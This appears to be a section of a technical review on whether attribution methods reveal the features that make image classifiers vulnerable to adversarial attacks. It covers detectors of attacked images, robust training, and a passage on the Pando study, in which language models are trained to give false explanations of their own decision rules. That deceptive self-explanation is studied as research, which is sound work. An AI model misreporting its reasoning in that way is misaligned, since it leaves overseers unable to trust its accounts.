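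Adebayo and colleagues planted other faults too. When they trained a network with 10% of the labels flipped, its maps of the mislabelled images looked much like those of a network trained with the correct labels, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 across all methods. They also gave pictures of clothing to networks trained for other tasks and compared the resulting maps with those from the correct network. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the similarity was 0.46 for LIME and 0.70 for the gradient map, so LIME revealed the wrong network more clearly. For the network trained on birds and dogs, the similarities were 0.72 and 0.70, so black-box access had no consistent effect.

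A map that highlighted the background did not always help people reject the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues showed 54 participants gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients maps and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a classifier for sale. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 2 for the network that relied on backgrounds and 4 for a normal one. With Integrated Gradients maps, it was 3 for both. For the other faults, people mostly judged the network by its wrong predictions and paid little attention to the maps.

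### Planted features that the user does not expect

An auditor looking for the cause of fragility usually doesn't know what the responsible feature looks like. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues recreated this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

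To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of them switched to the class with the signal, the network counted as "spurious". A "normal" network had to stay below 10% for every signal and class. They then compared the explanations of the two networks in three ways:

- **Known signal:** whether the spurious network's map highlights the signal in images that contain it.
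- **Unknown signal:** whether the two networks' maps differ on images without the signal. If they do not, a user who has only such images gets no warning.
- **False alarm:** whether the normal network's map also highlights the signal, although that network does not use it.

The attribution methods, all white-box, were the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. They found tags and stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but did less well on the blur. None reliably detected an unknown signal, and they sometimes highlighted a signal that the network ignored. According to Adebayo and colleagues, *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, by Zhou and colleagues, also found attribution methods ineffective for planted features that are not visible.

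The two failures have different implications for adversarial fragility. A map cannot highlight a hospital tag in an image that has no tag, so the failure on unknown signals partly reflects which images the user has. Non-robust features do not pose this problem, because they are present in ordinary images. The blur is more comparable to them, because it was also present in the image, and the methods still had trouble with it.

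Black-box methods might be even worse at detecting the blur. By default, LIME fills a hidden superpixel with its average colour, which blurs that patch completely. Hiding part of a blurred background could therefore leave the signal in place, and LIME would rate the background as unimportant. A sharper fill might reveal the signal, but the user would have to suspect blur to choose one.

The same paper also tested about 200 people. Those who did not know about the planted signal could not detect it with SmoothGrad maps, with rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction, or with TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies. Among people who knew about a visible signal, only TCAV seemed to help.

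*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. Its scores can compare different types of explainer, whereas Adebayo and colleagues used a different similarity measure for each type. Both approaches compare networks that rely on the signal with networks that do not. This helps researchers evaluate explainers, but an auditor who receives a single suspicious model has no clean version to compare it with.

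### Feature maps disturbed by an attack

In *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, Coppola and Lee (2024) asked which channels of a convolutional network contribute to the damage from an attack. A channel, or feature map, is one of the small grids that Grad-CAM weights and adds up.

Their method has four steps:

1. Run a clean image through the first convolutional layer and record every channel.
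2. Do the same for an attacked copy of the image.
3. Replace a few of the clean channels with the attacked ones, and leave the rest clean.
4. Pass this mixture through the rest of the network and measure how the scores and the label change.

The first layer of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 has 16 channels, which gives 560 possible sets of three. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, replacing the three most vulnerable channels lowered accuracy by 98 percentage points on images that the network had classified correctly. Replacing most other sets of three had little effect. The same three channels were the most damaging under two other attacks, including one that uses only predicted labels, although the size of the effect differed.

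Coppola and Lee changed the channels and observed the result, which is stronger evidence than a map of activations. Their experiment also requires more access than reading activations, since they had to write new values into the network. Querying the network cannot identify which channel is responsible, because reordering the channels and adjusting the next layer to match leaves every output unchanged.

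The result still does not identify which visual pattern the attacker exploited. Each channel responds to a pattern wherever it occurs, so knowing that channel 5 is vulnerable does not show which region of the image to highlight. A mixture of clean and attacked channels may also be unlike anything the network normally processes, as masked images may be in deletion tests.

Coppola and Lee found that channels with larger weights tend to be more vulnerable. Weight size can therefore help in deciding which channels to examine first, but large weights need not cause the vulnerability. In a simple network, doubling one channel's weights and halving the weights applied to its output changes neither the network's outputs nor the effect of swapping the channel. Coppola and Lee studied only the first layer of ordinarily trained networks, so later layers could show a different pattern.

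### A controlled test of access in language models

None of these image experiments compares an investigator who has only black-box information with one who has the same information plus white-box results. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for language models. Its results do not transfer directly to image classifiers, but its design isolates the value of internal access unusually well.

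Researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, such as a car's price and colour. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and some learned no explanation.

An AI investigator saw ten random inputs with the model's decisions and had to predict the model's decisions on new inputs. Some investigators also received the model's explanation or the results of one white-box tool. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

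| Information given | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Examples and input gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Examples and RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

RelP is a gradient-based method that scores how much each field contributes to the decision. Without a trained explanation, the two gradient-based methods did 2.9 to 4.7 percentage points better than the examples alone. Asking the model for its explanation worked better than any white-box tool when the explanation was truthful, but did slight harm when it was false.

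Most of the other white-box tools stayed within about one point of the examples alone. Zhong and colleagues describe them all this way, but circuit tracing, which tries to map the steps of a computation inside the model, was 2.3 points worse in the truthful group. More access to the model did not guarantee a better prediction.

The gradients helped more with finding the relevant fields than with predicting decisions. In the group without explanations, RelP raised the score for finding fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. This score combines how many of the right fields an investigator named with how many wrong ones it avoided. Knowing the fields was often not enough to predict decisions, because the investigator also had to work out the exact thresholds.

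A further analysis suggests why the other tools helped so little. The gradient-based scores depended largely on whether the hidden rule used a field. The scores from the logit lens, which reads intermediate layers as if they were the model's output, depended mostly on which field it was, whether or not the rule used it. Such a tool can show what information the model represents without showing which of it the model uses to decide.

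The black-box investigators in *Pando* received ten random examples and could not choose their own inputs, whereas LIME and similar explainers can. This restriction matters because changing one field at a time would often reveal which fields affect the decision. *Pando* therefore shows what gradients add to a fixed set of examples, but not how much they would add to well-chosen queries.

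## Comparisons across robust and fragile models, and across clean and attacked images

Researchers seldom know which features make an ordinary network fragile, but they can measure which of two networks is more fragile. For a controlled comparison, they can train the same architecture twice on the same photographs, once normally and once adversarially, on attacked images. If an explanation method produces nearly the same map for both networks, the map does not show the source of the fragility. Different maps are weaker evidence that the method does show it, because adversarial training also lowers a network's confidence and its accuracy on clean images, which could also change the maps.

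### Nine methods on twelve networks

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues made this comparison for five convolutional architectures trained on ImageNet in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022). They also included two ResNet-50 networks trained with AdvProp, a method that mixes clean and attacked images. They measured adversarial accuracy using seven steps of PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 3, which changes each value by about two levels out of 255 if spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image. The five ordinary networks reached at most 0.51% adversarial accuracy. Their robust counterparts reached 22% to 42%, but their clean accuracy was 11 to 21 percentage points lower.

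The paper sorts its nine explanation methods into three groups. The gradient group contains the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP. The class-activation group contains Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM, which takes the channel weights directly from the network's last layer. The perturbation group contains RISE, LIME, Meaningful Perturbation and Extremal Perturbation. Only RISE and LIME are black-box, because the last two use the network's gradients to find a mask.

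Two of the four scores compare a map with a hand-drawn box around the main object. The Pointing Game gives the percentage of images in which the map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box. The localization score uses a second box, drawn around the map's high-scoring area, and gives the percentage of images in which the area the two boxes share is more than half the total area they cover. The other two scores are the deletion and insertion tests.

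The table averages the published results over the five architectures. For each architecture, the researchers used 2,000 images that both the ordinary and the robust network classified correctly.

| Method | Access | Pointing Game, ordinary | Pointing Game, robust | Localization, ordinary | Localization, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Gradients | 72.5 | 84.2 | 42.2 | 51.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 79.2 | 85.3 | 44.1 | 45.8 |
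| SHAP, gradient version | Gradients | 78.6 | 85.2 | 39.3 | 45.9 |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients | 85.2 | 85.5 | 62.1 | 62.5 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Gradients | 72.8 | 67.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 |
| Extremal Perturbation | Gradients | 90.8 | 88.6 | 60.6 | 57.5 |
| LIME | Class scores | 79.5 | 76.5 | 45.9 | 45.1 |
| RISE | Class scores | 91.8 | 91.1 | 50.9 | 62.6 |

Robust networks scored significantly higher with the gradient group (p < 0.003). Nourelahi and colleagues found no significant difference for the other two groups.

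RISE is an exception to the group result. Its localization score rose on all five architectures, by 11.7 points on average, compared with 9.7 for the input gradient. A method that uses only queries can therefore give different maps for fragile and robust networks. However, the researchers tuned RISE separately for each network. The best mask grid was 3 by 3 or 4 by 4 for the robust networks and 6 by 6 or 7 by 7 for the ordinary ones. Coarser masks produce broader blobs, which may fit a box around an object better regardless of what the network relies on.

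The gain in RISE's localization score also disappeared on a second set of 2,000 random images, which the networks did not always classify correctly. The score rose for three architectures and fell for two, and the average fell from 43.1 to 42.1. The input gradient's score still rose for all five, from 37.1 to 43.8 on average.

The deletion and insertion tests are of little use for this comparison because both add up the probability that the network gives to the class, and robust networks give lower probabilities. If one network's probabilities are always half of another's, the same map scores half as much on both tests, which counts as better on deletion and worse on insertion. Robust networks did better on deletion and ordinary networks did better on insertion, whichever group of methods produced the maps. Across the networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation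 of 0.88.

RISE's insertion score on ResNet-50, for example, was 0.819 for the ordinary network and 0.469 for the robust one. The networks' average confidences were 0.89 and 0.56, respectively. Dividing each score by the network's average confidence gives roughly 0.92 and 0.84, which removes most of the gap.

### What the unchanged maps mean

LIME's scores may have stayed nearly the same because its maps leave out whatever adversarial training removed. The two-halves classifier from the theory section shows how this could happen. Half B has large weights that cancel out, so an attacker can reverse the decision by changing B alone. Setting all of B's weights to zero makes the classifier robust at the same budget, because an attacker can then lower the score of 0.572 by at most 0.154. Occlusion, LIME with a black fill, and Kernel SHAP produce the same map before and after this change when they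 treat each half as one unit, but the gradient map shifts from mostly B to only A.

Another possibility is that the gradient maps of ordinary networks are just noisy and adversarial training reduces the noise. That would explain why the black-box maps, which already highlighted the object, barely changed. RISE's top pixel was inside the box for 91.8% of images on the ordinary networks, while the input gradient's was inside for only 84.2% even on the robust ones.

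The box scores cannot distinguish between these readings, because they only measure whether a map falls on the object. A fragile texture in a cat's fur is also inside the box, so a map could shift from the cat's outline to its fur without changing its score. Both readings could also be true, because speckle in a gradient map is noise to someone looking for the cat, but FGSM uses the sign of every derivative, including those that appear as speckle.

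A cleaner gradient map does not reliably mean a more robust network. The ordinary MobileNet, with an adversarial accuracy of 0.01%, scored 79.1 on the Pointing Game with the input gradient. The robust AlexNet scored 79.9, although its adversarial accuracy was 22.3%. The comparison within one architecture is also uneven:

| ResNet-50 version | Adversarial accuracy | Pointing Game, input gradient |
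|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4% | 64.5 |
| AdvProp, one attack step | 69.0% | 75.6 |
| AdvProp, five attack steps | 73.6% | 73.2 |
| Adversarially trained | 36.1% | 86.2 |

The AdvProp networks withstood the attack best but had only middling gradient maps. Seven steps of PGD is a fairly weak test, so it may overstate their adversarial accuracy. Unless a stronger attack reverses the order, an auditor who used gradient maps to rank these four networks by robustness would rank them incorrectly.

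### Why robust networks have cleaner gradients

By 2019, several groups had noticed that the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks look more like the object in the picture. One explanation is that these networks no longer use non-robust features, so they are sensitive mainly to things people can see. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) explain the resemblance geometrically, using the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all images where the label changes.

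In a linear classifier, the decision boundary is flat and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving along the gradient is therefore the shortest way to change the label, so the gradient map shows what an attacker with an ℓ2 budget would change.

The networks they study consist of many small linear pieces, each with its own gradient. The nearest decision boundary often lies in a different piece from the image, so the gradient at the image can point towards a boundary that doesn't exist. They cite the fact that multi-step attacks usually outperform FGSM as evidence that this happens often. A fragile network's gradient map is therefore an imperfect guide to the changes that would fool it.

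Their main proposition limits the error. Let x′ be the nearest point on the boundary, n the normal vector there, and g(x) the gradient at the image. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance in the region between x and x′, then:

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖

A network whose gradient changes slowly has a small λ, and its gradient map stays close to the normal vector. But adversarial training also pushes the boundary further from the image, which increases ‖x − x′‖, so the proposition alone does not prove that robust networks have better-aligned gradients. For example, if λ falls from 10 to 2 while the distance rises from 0.2 to 1, the bound stays at 2.

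Wang, Fredrikson and Datta therefore measured the alignment. Finding the exact nearest boundary is computationally intractable, so they ran several strong attacks and kept the closest image that changed the label. They then computed the distance between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at that boundary point, for 1,500 ImageNet photographs and several versions of ResNet-50:

| Training | Average distance between the two gradients |
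|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.48 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 2.25 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 1.61 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 3 | 0.41 |

The distance depends on both the length and the direction of the gradients. Robust networks tend to have shorter gradients, which may explain part of the fall in distance. Comparing only the angles between gradients would separate the two effects.

The boundary gradients also help test whether ordinary maps are merely noisy. If the only problem were that the gradient at the image points the wrong way, the gradient at the boundary should fall on the object more. But both gradients placed 47% of their attribution inside the object's box on the ordinary ResNet-50, and both placed 60% there on the network trained with the ℓ2 budget. Adversarial training thus seems to change where the network is sensitive, not just how well the gradient points to the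 nearest boundary. The evidence is limited, since a gradient taken at a single boundary point can be noisy too.

Averaging along a path helped more. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients replaces the usual black baseline with the nearest adversarial example that the attacks found. On the ordinary network, it placed 54% of its attribution inside the box, compared with 50% for Integrated Gradients. On the robust network, the figures were 74% and 65%.

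The account covers only methods that compute gradients all the way back to the pixels. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta note that it does not directly describe Grad-CAM or perturbation methods, so it cannot explain why those methods' scores changed less consistently between ordinary and robust networks.

### High frequencies in white-box maps

Black-box methods often outscore white-box ones on standard tests, although they have less information about the network. To look for the cause, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, split each map into spatial frequencies, where low frequencies are broad patches and high frequencies are rapid changes from pixel to pixel. Averaged over 1,000 images, white-box maps had more high-frequency content than black-box maps, with Grad-CAM in between. The difference comes partly from the methods' design, since RISE's coarse, soft-edged masks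 allow little variation between neighbouring pixels.

Much of the high-frequency content came from max-pooling, which shrinks a grid by keeping only the largest value in each small window. On the backward pass, the position of that value receives the whole gradient and its neighbours receive none, which produces a checkerboard-like pattern. Average pooling shares the gradient equally, and networks that used it had less high-frequency content. An untrained ResNet-50 showed much the same pattern as a trained one, so the network does not have to learn it.

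The remedy, FORGrad, removes frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before computing the map. For each combination of network and method, Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off with the highest faithfulness score (insertion score minus deletion score) on 1,280 images. They then measured the result for ResNet-50 on 1,280 other images.

| Method | Access | Original score | With FORGrad | Seconds per 100 maps |
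|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Gradients | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 41 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | 0.23 | 0.37 | 48 |
| VarGrad | Gradients | 0.36 | 0.35 | 41 |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients | 0.31 | – | 5 |
| Occlusion | Class scores | 0.20 | – | 368 |
| Sobol | Class scores | 0.34 | – | 578 |
| RISE | Class scores | 0.41 | – | 626 |

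Sobol, like RISE, is a black-box method that masks several regions at random. After filtering, SmoothGrad scored higher than every black-box method in the comparison except RISE, and it took about a thirteenth of RISE's computing time. VarGrad already scored high without filtering and gained nothing from it.

The improvement is specific to the test used to select the filter. Another measure removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the score drops more when their attributions are higher. It barely changed for the input gradient, going from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the measure's bias towards high frequencies. They also suggest that black-box methods score well partly because they compute something close to what the tests measure.

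The filter may remove the signal that an attacker uses. Suppose the weights in half B of the two-halves classifier form a checkerboard. A low-pass filter then erases B from the gradient map and leaves A. Deleting the top-ranked pixels now lowers the classifier's score immediately, so the map's deletion score improves. Its insertion score also improves, even though the map no longer shows the half that makes the classifier fragile.

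Muzellec and colleagues argue that the removed frequencies carry no information. They used the gradient to predict how the network's output would change after a small change to the image. The filtered gradient did almost as well as the full one, and much better than a shuffled gradient or none. But they did not test attacks, and the direction of the change matters a great deal. In half B, well-chosen changes move the score more than twenty times as far as random changes of the same size typically do. So a pattern that contributes little to the response to arbitrary changes can still be what an attacker needs.

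The finding about untrained networks doesn't settle the question either. A pattern that comes from max-pooling is still part of the network's true gradient, so an attacker can follow it. But the pattern shifts as soon as a different pixel in a window becomes the largest, so it may apply only to changes much smaller than a typical attack. If so, filtering it out would lose little.

The direct test would be to attack a network using only the low-frequency part of the gradient, then only the high-frequency part, at the same budget. Muzellec and colleagues ran no attacks in this comparison, and they only hypothesize that filtering gradients during training might make networks more robust. Earlier work cited by Nourelahi and colleagues found that robust networks filter out high-frequency noise internally, which fits the idea that some of the speckle reflects real fragility.

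### Detecting attacked images from their attributions

The same comparison can be made with one network, between a clean photograph and its attacked copy. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that the attributions of attacked images are usually more spread out, and used this difference to build a detector.

The method starts from leave-one-out attribution, which is occlusion applied to one input value at a time. If f(x)_c is the probability of the predicted class c, the attribution of value i is:

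φᵢ = f(x)_c − f(x with value i set to 0)_c

Computing the φ values for a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 queries. The detector then computes their interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If a quarter of the values are above 0.004 and a quarter are below −0.002, the range is 0.006. The detector flags an image as suspicious if its range is unusually large. Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks move an image into an unstable region near the decision boundary, where small edits have larger effects.

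This score needs only queries, and it worked better than the same score computed from Integrated Gradients, so white-box access gave no advantage at this step. However, the score fails on attacks that make the network very confident of the wrong answer, probably because of the softmax function. With two classes, if the wrong class leads by 1 logit and deleting a pixel reduces that lead by 0.1, the probability falls by 0.02. If the lead is 10 logits, the same reduction lowers the probability by only about 0.000005, and the spread almost vanishes.

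To catch high-confidence attacks, Yang and colleagues computed the same spread for neurons in the network's middle layers and combined the results with a logistic regression, hence the "ML" (multi-layer) in the name. This takes no extra queries but requires access to the activations, so the detection rates below are for a white-box detector. They trained the regression on 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean images. The network was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and each rate is the share of attacked images that the detector caught while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones.

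| Attack | Detector trained on the same attack | Detector trained only on C&W |
|---|---|---|
| C&W, which searches for a very small successful change | 98% | – |
| PGD | 98% | 48% |
| FGSM | 99% | 14% |
| DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest boundary | 96% | 96% |
| Boundary Attack, which uses only predicted labels | 99% | 97% |
| JSMA, which changes only a few pixels | 82% | 91% |

The detector transferred well to attacks that search for small changes, but poorly to PGD and FGSM. After training on C&W attacks of mixed confidence, it caught 94% of high-confidence attacks but only 21% of low-confidence ones. On CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet, it caught 66% of C&W attacks even after training on them. A false-alarm rate of 5% is also high if attacks are rare. If one image in a thousand were attacked, the detector would wrongly flag about fifty clean images for every attacked one.

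Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, used a white-box explanation instead. They applied Deep SHAP to compute how much each neuron in the layer just before the class scores contributed to each class. Their CIFAR-10 network had 64 such neurons and ten classes, so each image had a "signature" of 640 numbers. They then trained a small neural network to tell the signatures of attacked images from those of clean ones.

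The researchers report an area under the detection curve of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. This is the chance that the detector scores a random attacked image higher than a random clean one. When they left one attack out of the training set and tested on it, the figures were 0.965 and 0.973. The detector appears to transfer to new attacks better than ML-LOO does, but it had trained on many kinds of attack instead of one.

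Neither paper tests an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it. Such tests matter because an attacker can often make an image that both fools the classifier and looks normal to the detector. Fidel and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten earlier detection methods, but leave attacks adapted to their own detector to future work. They expect these attacks to be difficult because their SHAP computation is not differentiable. That may slow down attacks that use gradients, but some attacks need only queries.

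### Detecting an attack without finding the feature

A detector can recognise an attack without identifying the feature that the attack used. The interquartile range reduces 3,072 attributions to one number. Shuffling the map's pixels would not change that number, so it contains no information about where the exploited pattern is or what it looks like. Middle-layer spreads add more numbers, but the logistic regression uses them only to classify images as attacked or clean.

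SHAP signatures come a little closer, because they show which neurons changed. In one example, an attack made the network label a car as a cat. Signatures of normal cars had five distinctive rows. After the attack, two of these remained and part of the usual cat pattern appeared. Fidel and colleagues suggest that the two remaining rows are robust car features and the three missing rows are non-robust ones. They call this speculation, and even if it is correct, it identifies neurons, not patterns in the image.

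Leave-one-out maps of a clean image and its attacked copy are also hard to compare because ML-LOO explains whichever class the network predicts. The first map may explain "car" while the second explains "cat", and the maps would then differ even if the network were using the same pixels in both cases. Explaining the same class in both images would avoid this. SHAP signatures avoid it by covering all ten classes, whatever the network predicts.

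An investigator who has both the clean and attacked images can learn more by querying the model. Restoring the clean pixels one patch at a time, and checking when the correct label returns, would show which parts of the perturbation the attack depended on. This resembles Coppola and Lee's swapping of channels, but does not require access to the network's internals. It would miss a pattern spread so widely that no single patch matters. It also requires an attacked image, which an auditor looking for fragile features before an attack does not have.

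### Minimal pixel sets across architectures

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) is a black-box comparison that covers larger and newer networks. It uses ReX to find the smallest set of pixels that is enough for each network to return its original label, and compares 15 networks from five architectures on 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Architecture | Average share of the image needed, across its three networks |
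|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network | 5.0% to 8.1% |
| EVA, a very large vision transformer | 5.4% to 7.0% |
| ViT, the standard vision transformer | 9.9% to 15.6% |
| ResNet | 13.4% to 14.4% |
| Inception | 23.0% to 25.0% |

The networks also relied on different pixels. The paper measures overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the total number in both sets. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no pixels. The best networks of each architecture had average overlaps of only 0.14 to 0.30, partly because their sets differed in size. If one set covers 5.4% of an image and the other covers 23%, the overlap cannot exceed about 0.38, even if the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger one. The measured overlap between the two networks with sets of those sizes, EVA Giant and Inception V4, was 0.14, so they mostly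 used different pixels.

These results show that query-only explanations can reveal large differences between networks, but the results do not show which networks are easier to attack. The paper uses set size to judge how well a network handles masked images, and it reports no adversarial attacks. It suggests that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, since the network names an object from very little evidence. But a network that recognises a seashell from 5% of the pixels might be relying on a robust shape or a fragile texture, and the set would be the same size in either case.

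The sets covered about 2.6 percentage points more of the image's area when the network was wrong. The paper proposes using set size as a check on individual predictions. The difference is small compared with the gap between architectures, so any threshold would have to be specific to one network. The difference was also measured on ordinary mistakes, and it might not hold for attacked images that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

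The 15 networks differ in architecture, size, pretraining data and input resolution, so even if we knew how their robustness differed, it would be hard to connect that difference to the pixel sets. Running ReX on the pairs of ordinary and adversarially trained networks that Nourelahi and colleagues used would be a better test, because the architecture and photographs are the same within each pair.

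## Training guided by black-box explanations

Nayyem et al. and Wang et al., two overlapping teams, used LIME to choose which parts of an image a classifier should rely on less. Their retrained networks resisted attacks much better than ordinary ones. But both teams also retrained on attacked images, which makes a network more robust even without explanations, and neither paper measured how much LIME added.

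### The refinement loop

Both papers describe a cycle of explaining and retraining:

1. Train a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, in the ordinary way.
2. Run LIME on a set of images and record the absolute value of each coefficient.
3. Flag a feature as spurious if it exceeds any one of three thresholds.
4. Retrain the network with the flagged features blacked out, a penalty on its gradients at those features, and extra training images attacked with FGSM.
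5. Run LIME on the new network, flag features again, and repeat until the robustness or the maps stop changing.

The retraining minimises a sum of three terms:

loss = L(ordinary images) + α · L(FGSM images) + λ · penalty

penalty = average over flagged features j of (∂f/∂xⱼ)²

Here α sets the weight of the attacked images and λ the weight of the penalty. Nayyem and colleagues list masking, the penalty and adversarial training as alternatives, while the algorithm of Wang and colleagues uses all three together. Nayyem and colleagues also allow the FGSM attack to change only the flagged features. Neither paper gives the thresholds, the values of α and λ, the perturbation budget of the training attacks or the number of rounds, so other researchers could not repeat the experiment exactly.

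The formulas also leave the unit of explanation unclear. LIME normally produces one coefficient per superpixel, whereas the gradient has a value for every pixel and colour, yet both papers index them with the same j. Signed gradients could cancel out when summed within a superpixel, as in the two-halves classifier from the theory section. Nayyem and colleagues then merge the flags from the whole dataset into a single set. Superpixels don't correspond across photographs, so the set would have to contain pixel positions, and masking would black out the same positions in every picture.

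Masking alone may do little to reduce fragility. In a linear classifier, each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its pixel, so a pixel that is always black leaves its weight unchanged. If a trainer blacked out the two-halves classifier's fragile half, B, in every training image, the weights on that half would stay at +0.05 and −0.05, and an attacker could exploit them once the classifier was given complete images again. A convolutional network reuses the same weights at every position, so masking one region does not freeze them, but the network can still learn fragile patterns from the visible regions.

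The gradient penalty acts directly on the weakness. With B flagged, the penalty is 0.05² = 0.0025, and halving B's weights cuts it to 0.000625. B still contributes nothing to the clean image's score, which stays at 0.572. An attacker who changes every pixel in both halves by 0.03 can now lower that score by only 0.538, which is not enough to reverse the decision.

### Three tests for a spurious feature

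The formal rule flags feature j if any of these conditions holds:

|βⱼ| > τ, or |∂f/∂xⱼ| > s, or Var(βⱼ) > v

The LIME coefficient is βⱼ, and its variance is measured over slightly altered copies of the image. The thresholds are τ for attribution, s for gradient sensitivity and v for instability.

As written, the attribution test flags every feature that strongly influences the network's output. In the cat photograph used earlier, LIME gave the face a coefficient of 0.66 and the grass 0.06. With τ = 0.5, the test flags the face but not the grass.

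The reference network that Wang and colleagues describe, a well-trained ResNet-50, is a safeguard against this. They compare it with the network under repair in both the attribution test and the gradient test, but neither their formal rule nor their algorithm's inputs include it.

The safeguard would have limits even if the algorithm included it. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Nourelahi and colleagues tested kept only 0.4% accuracy under attack, so a well-trained network is not necessarily robust. Ilyas and colleagues found that attacks often transfer between network designs, which suggests the designs share fragile features. The safeguard would miss any fragile feature that the reference network shares with the network under repair. An adversarially trained reference network might avoid this problem, but a developer who has one already has a robust classifier.

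The three tests behave differently on the two-halves classifier, where A contributes most to the decision but B is easier to attack. For the instability test, suppose we make each altered copy by adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to every pixel.

| Quantity tested | Half A | Half B |
|---|---|---|
| LIME coefficient, black fill | 3.072 | 0 |
| Size of the gradient at each pixel | 0.01 | 0.05 |
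| Variance of the LIME coefficient | 0.00005 | 0.00115 |

The attribution test picks the wrong half, but the other two find B if their thresholds are suitable. Of those two, the instability test is more interesting because it requires only queries. In a linear model, the variance of a superpixel's coefficient is the variance of the noise times the sum of the squared weights. The test therefore measures sensitivity to small changes, unlike a single LIME map.

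On a real network, LIME's random masks and the effect of noise on the segmentation also make the coefficients vary. Neither paper mentions keeping the masks and the segmentation fixed to prevent this.

### What access each step needs

| Step | Access needed |
|---|---|
| LIME maps and the attribution test | Class scores |
| Instability test | Class scores for many altered copies |
| Gradient test | Input gradients |
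| Masking | Labelled images and a way to retrain |
| Gradient penalty | Input gradients and weights |
| FGSM training | Input gradients and weights |

Only LIME and the instability test are black-box parts of the diagnosis. An outsider could estimate the gradients from queries, but to apply the penalty, the trainer must also calculate how each weight affects those gradients, which normally means backpropagating through the gradient calculation. The results are therefore evidence about a white-box training method that includes a black-box explainer.

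A customer who can fine-tune a model only through an interface could run a reduced version by querying the model, computing LIME maps, blacking out the flagged regions and uploading the altered images for training. This would be a real test of black-box guidance, but neither paper reports results for it.

Guiding training with LIME also takes a lot of computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one round of maps takes 50 million queries at LIME's default of 1,000 per image. Running the instability test on ten copies of each image would take another 500 million. A developer can compute the gradients for the same images with 50,000 forward and backward passes.

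### The robustness bound

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that suppressing spurious features makes a network harder to attack. Let m be the predicted class's lead over a rival class, and let G be the sum over all pixels of the absolute gradient of that lead. If no pixel changes by more than r, the lead falls by at most about r · G. An attack therefore needs:

r ≥ m / G

The paper derives this inequality in a more general form. It then replaces G with a smaller sum that leaves out the flagged features because their gradients are below a small threshold. A smaller denominator gives a larger bound, so the network appears more robust. But an attacker can still change the flagged pixels, and the sum of many small gradients can be large.

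Suppose the lead is 2, the gradients of the unflagged pixels sum to 20, and each of 1,000 flagged pixels has a gradient of up to 0.01. The paper's formula gives a minimum attack of 2/20 = 0.1. The flagged pixels can add 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 to the denominator, so the first-order argument supports only 2/30, or about 0.067. Flagging more pixels always raises the claimed bound, even if a trainer picks them at random. If every pixel were flagged, the denominator would be zero and the bound infinite.

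The final formula also uses the gradient of the predicted class's score instead of the gradient of its lead. For the three-pixel classifier from the first section, this overstates the budget an attack needs, even with no pixels flagged. Cat leads dog by 0.2, and the gradient of the cat score is (4, 0, 1), so the formula implies that an attack needs a budget of at least 0.2/5 = 0.04. But FGSM changed the label with a budget of 0.03. The gradient of the lead is (4, −3, 1), which gives the correct minimum of 0.2/8 = 0.025.

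The paper assumes that the flagged features have LIME scores below τ, but no step of the proof uses this assumption, so the argument supports reducing gradients whichever method selects the features. Even the corrected inequality is only approximate for a deep network, because the gradient is not constant.

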